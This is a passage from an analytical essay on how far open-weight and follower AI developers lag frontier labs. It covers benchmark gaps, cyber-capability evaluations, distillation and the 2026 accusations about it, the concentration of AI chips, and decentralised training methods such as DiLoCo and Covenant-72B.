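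Later tests of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, support both explanations. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. K3 completed the whole chain in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven, which looks like a difference in reliability. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reaches a similar conclusion from other long tasks, on which closed models first succeeded only in early 2026.

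However, K3 seemed to lack the skill that ExploitBench tests, which is turning known software flaws into working attacks. The benchmark uses 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading US models scored 76.2%, K3 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the US models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. UK AISI and CAISI did not say how many months K3 lags. They based its overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone, so that score has a wide margin of error.

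Open models were also cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so one Opus run cost as much as about 70 DeepSeek runs. Comparing models at equal cost would shorten the lag if failures are partly bad luck, but extra runs won't help if the model can't do a necessary step at all.

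### How soon the frontier fits on a home computer

The lags above are for the best open models, whatever hardware they need. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. This matters for plans to control access through data centres, because such models can run outside them.

The best open models have since become very large. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a set-up of 64 or more chips for running it. On Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. Even a model that fits on a single chip may be far too large for a home user's hardware. One that Tom's Hardware mentions needs at least 180 gigabytes of memory, several times what a consumer card has.

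Mozilla doesn't convert these differences into months, so they can't be used to check Epoch AI's figure of a year. But a four-month lag clearly doesn't apply to someone with a single graphics card.

### What distorts the lag

When developers tune their models to well-known tests, the lag looks shorter than it is. V4 Pro roughly matched closed models two months older on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, but on CAISI's tests it roughly matched GPT-5, which was eight months older. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to report. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was also shorter on public tests than on private ones.

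Tuning is probably only part of the explanation. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive, a public set of hacking challenges, scoring 32% to GPT-5.5's 71%, so some kinds of task may be harder for open models whether or not the questions are secret. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the closed US ones do, but thinks it would be naive to credit their results to that alone. Closed developers can have the same problem. Lambert points out that Google's Gemini 3 had very high scores but hardly featured among the agents people were using.

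Unreleased closed models also make the lag look too short, because outsiders can't score them. For example, OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so a lag measured from the release date leaves out nearly four months in which OpenAI had the capability and the public didn't. Open developers also have models before they release them, but Epoch AI thinks leading closed developers sometimes hold back their best ones for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

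Open models can look further behind than they are if testers don't find the prompts, tools and settings that get the best performance out of them, a process called elicitation. UK AISI made no special effort to do this for the open models and says it probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Testers who use outside hosting companies may also get a faulty version of an open model. CAISI avoided this by running the models on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' results.

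Gaps in testing can also make the lag look longer than it is. Epoch AI warned in October 2025 that it had too few results to score several new open models, which were probably better than the best open model on its chart. If testers run more closed models than open ones, closed models get more chances to pass a given score early by luck.

Saturated benchmarks, on which most good models get nearly everything right, make the lag look too short and can hide it entirely, because they can't separate the newest models. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Mythos Preview 95.0%, but on PortBench they scored 41.7% and 80.1%. Tests that are too hard for every model also hide the lag until the first model starts to solve them.

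Lambert also notes that closed developers are moving into fields such as accounting, law and healthcare, where training data are private and good benchmarks are scarce. If open models are further behind in these fields, as Lambert expects, existing benchmarks understate the lag.

The evidence is stronger for the distortions that make the lag look shorter than for those that make it look longer. A prompt that adds 5 to 10% to a mathematics test score can't explain why an open-weight model scores half as much as Mythos Preview on PortBench. For general ability, six to eight months is therefore probably a better estimate of the lag than four, and the lag is longer on unfamiliar tasks.

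This correction makes it much less puzzling that followers keep up. The lag formula gave a catch-up rate of 250 for a follower four months behind with a tenth of the leader's compute. On the same assumptions, the rate would be 25 for a lag of six months, 8 for eight months and 4 for ten months. The last three rates are within the range of published estimates, but those estimates already include some distillation, so this doesn't show that followers could keep up alone.

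## How followers have caught up in practice

A developer can stay within months of the leaders by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of their models (distillation). Only invention shows that progress itself is decentralised, because copying depends on other developers' ideas, and distillation also depends on access to their models.

Epoch AI judges each way of catching up by whether it helps the follower more than the leader, because an equal gain for both leaves the gap in compute unchanged.

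### Invention

DeepSeek is the usual example of a follower that invents things. One of its methods, multi-head latent attention, keeps a compressed record of the text a model has already read, which saves memory on long texts. Another, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes reinforcement learning cheaper. Developers often train a second network to judge whether an answer is better than expected. With GRPO, the model answers the same question several times and the answers are compared with each other:

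*advantage = (reward for this answer − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards*

If two of eight answers are correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer therefore has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely, without needing a second network.

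In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model trained with GRPO. OpenAI had previewed o1, the first reasoning model, four months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and o1 about 4 × 10^25. The o1 figure is speculative because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and needed little extra compute to teach it to reason.

If the tenfold difference is real, some of it came from starting later. R1's base model came out about seven months after GPT-4o. At a catch-up rate of 3 to 6, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of 1.9 to 2.8 in that time. The remaining factor of 3.5 to 5 could come from DeepSeek's skill, help from other companies' models or an error in the guess about o1. R1 was also slightly worse than o1, by 12 points on Cloutier and colleagues' combined score. DeepSeek did not close that gap until May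 2025, when it released an updated version.

Scarcity may encourage invention. A developer with few chips has more reason to try risky ideas that save compute, while a leader loses much more if an experiment fails in a huge training run. But leaders can run more experiments and offer better salaries. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. It also points out that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. Both companies had a lot of compute, though some of those ideas may not have needed much.

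DeepSeek also published its methods, so the leaders can use them too. Its record is good evidence that useful inventions come from outside the richest companies, but much weaker evidence that a follower can overtake those companies through such inventions.

### Copying

The best-documented case of copying is RoseTTAFold, a protein-structure predictor that a small academic team built within seven months after DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 appeared. The team knew AlphaFold 2's general design but not its exact architecture or training methods, which DeepMind published on the same day as the team's paper.

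The copy was good but not equal. On a 100-point measure of how well predicted shapes match real ones, Epoch AI reads the scores as 80.3 for RoseTTAFold and 90.2 for AlphaFold 2. It estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP to train, about half as much as AlphaFold 2. (Pilz and colleagues' figure for AlphaFold is about thirty times lower than Epoch AI's, so these estimates are rough.)

Similarly, several developers released reasoning models within months of o1, some with several times less training compute. Knowing that something is possible seems to be a large part of what helps rivals, because they can then justify spending money on it. Leading developers benefit too. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

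Cloutier and colleagues describe a repeating cycle in which a closed developer jumps ahead and others work out what it did. They find that open models catch up about twice as fast in each cycle, taking 8.5 months after o1 and 4.8 months after Claude Opus 4.5. The trend rests on only three cycles, and the last figure depends on which closed model is used as the starting point. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open models took six months to pass it. The catch-up times also include any help open models got from distillation.

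Copying has a minimum delay because the follower has to train a model. Even if it understood a new method on the day of its release, training might take three months, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Epoch AI points out that leaders also copy followers, by hiring their researchers and reading their papers.

### How distillation works

To distil a model, a developer collects a large set of questions and tasks and sends them to the stronger model, the teacher. The developer then discards poor answers and trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers one token at a time. If the teacher shows its reasoning, the student can learn that too. The developer can also use the teacher to score the student's answers during reinforcement learning.

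Strictly speaking, distillation means training the student to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the finished text, but outsiders usually get only the text.

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Epoch AI compares the results on two mathematics benchmarks, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions:

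| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps 86% of the teacher's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME, which has harder problems. Its GPQA score isn't far above the 25% that guessing would give. A developer who looked only at MATH would greatly overestimate how much of the teacher's ability a small model keeps.

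The distillation took little compute. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. One pass through them with the 32-billion-parameter student takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, a five-thousandth of R1's training compute. But the student was already a capable model. If Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens, the figure Cloutier and colleagues give for the 72-billion-parameter version, that training took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly as much as R1. Anyone with a few servers could do the distillation, but only because DeepSeek and Alibaba, two large companies, had already trained the models it relied on.

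### Why distillation narrows the gap without closing it

Epoch AI has to estimate the benefit of distillation from scattered evidence. In the Qwen experiments, distillation cut the pre-training compute needed severalfold on GPQA and by orders of magnitude on MATH. The savings look smaller across a wider range of tasks. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, though other improvements may account for part of that. OpenAI's "mini" models are plausibly several times smaller than the models they were distilled from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the smaller model does worse on tests that need a lot of factual knowledge.

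This evidence is the basis for Epoch AI's guess that distillation is worth a factor of several. There are reasons to doubt that it could be worth a factor of ten. Small models can't absorb all of a large model's knowledge, and distilled models may do well on familiar benchmarks but badly elsewhere. To reason well in many settings, a follower's model also needs its own reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. And leaders can keep their best models to themselves.

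The lag formula shows how much a factor of several matters. If distillation makes the follower's compute *d* times as effective, then

*lag in years = ln(G/d) / (ln r + ln g)*

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute lags by 11 months without distillation, if the catch-up rate is 3 and compute grows fourfold a year. The lag falls to 8 months if *d* is 2, and to 6 months if *d* is 3. Modest help from distillation is therefore enough to explain a lag of six to eight months, but a higher catch-up rate would produce the same lag without distillation.

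### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. (It doesn't sell Claude in China.) OpenAI had made similar allegations against DeepSeek and others that month in a memo to a US congressional committee, according to Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*

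Anthropic accused more companies, and reported much larger numbers, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September:

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million, May to July |
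| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not accused | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

In an advisory quoted by CyberScoop, three US security agencies called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". At the end of September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a large scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

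None of the three companies named in February had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the US advisory in September, calling the allegations groundless and describing distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

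Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and uses its findings to argue for export controls. Still, it seems likely that large-scale distillation took place, since OpenAI also reports it.

How much the followers gained is far less certain, because the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a model improved. Epoch AI assumes about 10,000 tokens per exchange, which gives MiniMax at least 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. Lambert thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model's later training. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to only 1.5 billion tokens, too few to explain much of its success before 2026. Anthropic says that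 in its own experiments distillation produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it doesn't report their size. A convincing test would be to train the same model with and without the teacher's outputs and compare the results.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model, almost twice the size of DeepSeek's V4. On the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). All three rivals were less than two months old.

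However, Moonshot chose those 35 benchmarks, of which 24 test vision or agentic work and none tests long documents, hacking or serious mathematics. Independent results are mixed. K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives heavy weight to agents and coding. It also beat Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own tests, though they still prefer Fable for their daily work. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older. scaling01's preliminary estimate on the Epoch Capabilities Index places K3 about five months behind the frontier, close to the usual lag for open models.

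K3's size suggests that compute mattered to its success, though some present it as a triumph of method over compute. Using remarks by the head of Cursor, a coding company, scaling01 infers that Opus 4.8 has around 1.5 trillion parameters. Others estimate that GPT-5.6 has about 3 trillion. If these figures are right, Moonshot got close to the leaders with a model at least as large as theirs. K3 also needs more reasoning to get its answers, according to scaling01. Parameter count is only a rough guide to training compute, especially for mixture-of-experts models, but K3 is not evidence that a group with a small budget could have done the same.

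Distillation may also have contributed, though researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said the US claims about K3 lacked evidence, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Fable 5 had been on sale for only 37 days when Moonshot announced K3, so Moonshot had little time to distil it. Older Claude models are a more plausible source, since Anthropic reported 3.4 million exchanges with Moonshot as early as February.

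Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot answered some customers' requests with Claude while presenting the answers as Kimi's, almost 300,000 times in ten days. If so, anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's own service may have partly tested Claude. Testers who run the published weights on their own machines avoid this problem.

### Openness is a choice

The lag of open-weight models also depends on who decides to publish. Suppose three followers are 4, 7 and 10 months behind the leader, and all of them publish their weights. The open-weight lag is then 4 months. It would rise to 7 months if the closest follower stopped publishing, or fall to zero if the leader published its best model. Either decision would change the lag without changing how good any developer is at building AI.

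Companies change their minds about whether to release their models openly. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in July 2024, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed and offer open versions "eventually". Alibaba has published most of its models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024. Baidu moved the other way, citing DeepSeek's success when it released ERNIE 4.5 as an open model. So few developers are near the frontier that one such decision can change the measured lag of open models by months. The lag of the best followers, open or closed, is a better measure of who can build models near the frontier.

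### Signs of dependence

The time to independent reproduction is the most direct indicator. It runs from the first public demonstration of a capability until a group without access to the leader's model or unpublished methods achieves the same thing. RoseTTAFold came close to matching AlphaFold 2 in seven months. This time is harder to measure for language models because few developers fully disclose their training data.

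Followers' progress after leaders restrict access is another indicator. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new safeguards had cut the data distillers collect from Claude by around 90 to 99%. If distillation gives followers a factor of 3, the lag formula predicts that losing it would eventually lengthen their lag from about 6 months to 11.

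A lag that stays short would be harder to interpret, because followers can keep using data they already have, buy saved conversations from resellers or switch to another company's model. Anthropic says that Z.ai switched when safeguards on Fable 5 hindered it. Even after a 99% cut, a campaign of Alibaba's size would still have 1.5 million exchanges in three months. At 10,000 tokens each, that is nearly four times as much data as DeepSeek used to distil R1. A fair test would need all the leading companies to restrict access, and would look only at models whose training began afterwards.

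Models that are never on general sale offer a cleaner comparison. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 and says it has seen no attempts to distil it. scaling01 projects that Moonshot and Z.ai will match it around the end of 2026, nearly nine months later. If they meet that date, it would suggest that they can reach that level without distilling the strongest model. But Fable 5, which scores almost as high, went on sale in June, so this comparison covers only two months in which followers had no comparable model to learn from.

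The share of compute that followers use for research is a useful check on all of these. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. They would have little reason to do this if they could just copy what works. If the share fell while the lag stayed the same, the followers would probably be relying more on other companies' research.

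## Who has the chips, and whether scattered chips can be pooled

A follower that copies a leader's methods and distils the leader's model still needs chips to train its own model, and more chips to run it. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

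### Who owns the chips

These estimates are in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI converts other chips by comparing the peak number of 8-bit operations they can do per second. A Google TPUv7 therefore counts as about 2.3 H100s, though its real performance relative to an H100 depends on the job.

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates who owns them from sales. Its *Methodology* estimates each manufacturer's sales from revenue and average prices, then divides the chips among buyers. Nvidia regularly discloses that its largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half between companies using analysts' estimates, and checks the results for Microsoft and Meta against their capital spending. It credits Google and Amazon with the chips they design themselves. The evidence is weakest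 for Oracle, which has only a single analyst estimate covering 2024.

Epoch AI originally put the five companies' share at about two-thirds. The later, higher figure reflects a correction rather than new chip purchases. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) explains that the earlier version had counted about a million H100-equivalents twice, once as Oracle's and once under "Other", which made the world total about 5% too large. Correcting the total raises a 68% share to 71%.

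Google has about a quarter of the total, or 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together have just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median would raise the Chinese share to roughly 9%.

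Much of the rest belongs to smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Projects backed by governments outside the United States made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that companies seem to own most of these projects. Few states therefore own large stocks of chips.

Sales figures don't show where the chips are, but Epoch AI also surveys individual data centres. By September 2026, that survey covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Neither the sales figures nor the survey includes the graphics cards in people's home computers.

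### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. They rent them, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave in OpenAI's case and from Amazon and Google in Anthropic's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five developers were using in December 2025, for research, training and inference together:

| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
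|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) relies on evidence of widely varying quality. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity, which Epoch AI converts into a number of chips. The figure for Anthropic relies on a leaked memo in which OpenAI, its main rival, estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. For Google DeepMind and Meta, Epoch AI has to guess how much of the parent company's computing goes to the AI laboratory rather than to other work, such as choosing which advertisements to show. It puts DeepMind's share of Google's working chips at 46%, with a plausible range of 32% to 67%.

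A common index of concentration is the sum of the users' squared shares. It equals 1 for a single user and 1/*n* for *n* equal users, so dividing 1 by the index gives an equivalent number of equal users. The medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, and the index is

*0.284² + 0.258² + 0.194² + 0.163² + 0.100² ≈ 0.22*

or about 4.5 equal users. The uncertainty about DeepMind hardly matters here: at the top of its interval, the equivalent number only falls to 4.1.

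The index measures how evenly chips are split among these five developers, but not how many everyone else has. With five users, the equivalent number cannot exceed five. If the index covered the whole world and all other users were very small, the equivalent number would be between 17 and 31, depending on how many of the world's chips were working. Ownership looks more concentrated. Google owns a quarter of the chips and the other four companies together own 46%, which is enough to keep the equivalent number of owners below nine.

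The number of working chips is uncertain because installation takes time. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million were in operation. It concludes that the five developers probably used less than half of the working total. The newer medians put their share at 38% if 16 million were working and 51% if 12 million were, so "less than half" is likely but not certain.

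No full breakdown of the remainder exists. Its users probably include smaller language-model developers, companies that run open-weight models, and developers of video, biology and robotics systems. Recommendation systems account for a large part of it, since the programs that fill Instagram feeds are now large models. Most of this capacity is in use, and other developers would have to outbid its present users to get it.

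The leading developers are already increasing their share of the world's computing power. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. If the top two developers started with 20% of the total and grew at OpenAI's rate while the world's stock kept tripling each year, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents. A planner who looked only at ownership would miss this shift of computing power from one frontier developer to another.

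### Why a copied model still needs chips

Many organisations could afford to rent enough chips for one training run. At 30% of an H100's peak 8-bit speed, DeepSeek-R1's estimated 4 × 10^24 FLOP would take about 1.9 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, within Epoch AI's range of recent contract prices, that would cost less than $4 million. This excludes the cost of experiments, but a group that downloads an open-weight model doesn't even have to pay for the training run.

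Chips also limit how much a group can run a model. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and inference. At that split, it would have had around 870,000 H100-equivalents for inference at the end of the year. Renting 64 H100s, the smallest number of chips that Mozilla lists for running Kimi K3, would cost about $1.1 million a year. If OpenAI and a group with 64 H100s ran the same model, OpenAI could do about 13,600 times as much work with it.

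*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) argues that releasing a model's weights doesn't spread its capabilities on a large scale, because most people can't afford the chips to run many copies, and those chips usually sit in data centres where a government can intervene. This is convincing for uses that depend on volume, such as replacing a company's staff or running thousands of research agents, but much weaker when one success is enough. A full-length attack on one of UK AISI's simulated networks cost only $46 with an open model, and a criminal gang wouldn't need many copies to attempt one.

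The same chips also do more work each year. According to a November 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The same amount of compute could therefore support almost 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. However, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply, and that rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Groups that rent a few chips could be priced out by companies that earn more from each chip.

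### How separate sites can train one model

Small groups might get around the shortage by combining their chips over the internet. The difficulty is communication between the chips. In each step of ordinary training, chips work on different pieces of text and calculate how to adjust each of the model's parameters, then average their adjustments and update the model. Connections inside a data centre are fast enough for the chips to exchange adjustments at every step.

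Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters and each adjustment takes two bytes. A full set of adjustments is 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits, which takes 1,600 seconds (about 27 minutes) to send at 100 megabits a second. If a training step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange adjustments after every step, the chips compute only 0.6% of the time.

DiLoCo, a method that DeepMind researchers published in 2023, makes the exchange much less frequent:

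1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for up to 500 steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved in total.
4. The sites exchange these totals, average them and apply the average to the original copy.
5. They all start again from the updated model.

With θ for the shared parameters, θᵣ for site *r*'s parameters after training alone, and *α* for the size of the update, the fourth step is

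*new θ = θ − α × average of (θ − θᵣ)*

When *α* is 1, the new model is the average of the sites' models. In the example, 500 steps take 5,000 seconds and the exchange takes 1,600, so the chips now work 76% of the time.

Compression helps further. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each site sends only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. The sites save most of what they don't send and add it to their next update. For the 10-billion-parameter model, this cuts the exchange from 27 minutes to 22 seconds.

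But the sites' models drift apart while they train alone, so averaging them works less well. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites results in which going from one site to eight was as bad as losing a third of the compute. If every further eightfold increase in sites had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

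DiLoCo also requires every site to hold the whole model, so home computers can train only small models. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the model's layers into seven groups. Each machine holds one group, and no participant ever has the complete model. A machine processes the text with its layers and passes the results to a machine with the next group. The system compresses these results about a hundredfold to fit through a home connection. Machines with the same layers periodically average a small part of their parameters in the background. If a machine drops out, the software sends its work to another.

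### One company with several data centres

Large companies can use these methods too. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Kryś and colleagues suggest calling training "distributed" when one organisation coordinates several data centres, and "decentralised" when many parties contribute chips and no central organisation is in charge.

Their main reason is electricity. The largest training runs needed well over 100 megawatts in 2025, and projections for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts or more, which is hard to obtain in one place. A company could split a 10-gigawatt run across ten sites and connect them with its own optical fibre, which carries far more data than the public internet.

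Distributed training therefore helps the biggest developers grow and makes the size of the largest data centre a poor guide to the size of the largest possible run. A developer might split a run between cloud providers to stay below a legal compute threshold. But the sites are still large, and one company decides what happens at all of them.

### The largest runs over the internet

Decentralised runs are much smaller. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an early project that took volunteers 22 days on consumer hardware and would have taken more than three months on a server with eight V100 chips. The table shows later runs, with compute calculated as six times parameters times tokens. The last column compares them with the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

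| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Grok 4's compute relative to the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 8,000 times |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1,700 times |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1,100 times |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 19,000 times |

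Covenant-72B is the most impressive of these. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, while Consilience scored 24.2%, no better than guessing. Covenant-72B's score was slightly above that of Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in its own data centres on nearly twice as much text, but it did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests. The comparison isn't controlled, because Covenant-72B was also trained on newer and better data. Covenant-72B does show that training over the internet can produce a respectable model, though one about as good as a model from July 2023.

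Anyone could join the Covenant run without permission, but each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. On average, about 17 participants contributed at a time, and at least 70 contributed over the whole run. The group was closer to a consortium of small data centres than to a crowd of hobbyists. A validator checked whether each participant's update improved the model's predictions, and a blockchain system paid those whose updates passed.

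Lidin and colleagues report that participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, which would mean the chips were working 94.5% of the time. But the connection speeds they give imply a much longer exchange. At the paper's compression ratio, each update is about 16 gigabits and would take 143 seconds to upload at 110 megabits a second. Downloading 19 other updates at 500 megabits a second would take another ten minutes. Perhaps the actual connections were faster. Even with the slower exchange, the chips would have been working about 60% of the time, so the method would still be practical.

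Pluralis-8B is better evidence about ordinary people's hardware. Avraham and colleagues trained it over 40 days on 330 machines, most with consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as a data centre with H100s, and the model learned almost as well as one trained centrally. Pluralis, the company behind it, ran the service that admitted machines and assigned them layers of the model, so the run had a central point that someone could shut down.

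Reinforcement learning should be easier to spread out, because most of the work is generating answers, and machines can do that independently with a slightly outdated copy of the model. For INTELLECT-2, the start-up Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to continue training an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Later tests suggested that INTELLECT-2 was worse than the model it started from, though decentralised training may not have been the cause. Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

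### Whether pooled training could reach the frontier

The compute used in decentralised training runs grew 600,000-fold between 2020 and 2025, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training compute grew about fivefold a year. Epoch AI calculates that decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued, but thinks they are unlikely to do so before 2030.

The gap in computing speed between the network that trained Covenant-72B and a frontier data centre may be larger than Epoch AI's essay suggests. The essay puts the network at about a 300th of the data centre's speed. The batch sizes and timings in the Covenant paper imply about 7 × 10^16 FLOP per second, which is less than a 4,000th of the 3 × 10^20 that Epoch AI gives for the data centre.

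Epoch AI compares decentralised training with two projects that pooled many computers, Folding@home and Bitcoin. Folding@home, in which volunteers' computers simulated proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second at its peak. A network that fast could do 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, about as much as GPT-4's training took but far less than Grok 4's. Bitcoin's computing equipment is worth about $30 billion. The same money would pay for a gigawatt-scale AI data centre and a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, which is enough for a frontier model.

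The lag formula roughly converts a thousandfold gap in compute into a delay. With a catch-up rate of 3 to 6, decentralised developers would need 17 to 20 months to match today's best models if their compute kept growing 20-fold a year, and 24 to 31 months if it grew only as fast as the frontier's. Covenant-72B did worse, coming out 32 months after Llama 2, which was itself behind GPT-4.

Continued 20-fold growth would have required a run of about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP by December 2026, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1's training used. Growth beyond that depends more on money than on bandwidth. Volunteers alone might reach the scale of Folding@home, but to reach Bitcoin's scale, a network would have to pay participants as well as Bitcoin does. Investors with $30 billion to spend on training could instead build a data centre, which would train a better model with the same number of chips.

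## Where the measures agree, where they clash and how to combine them

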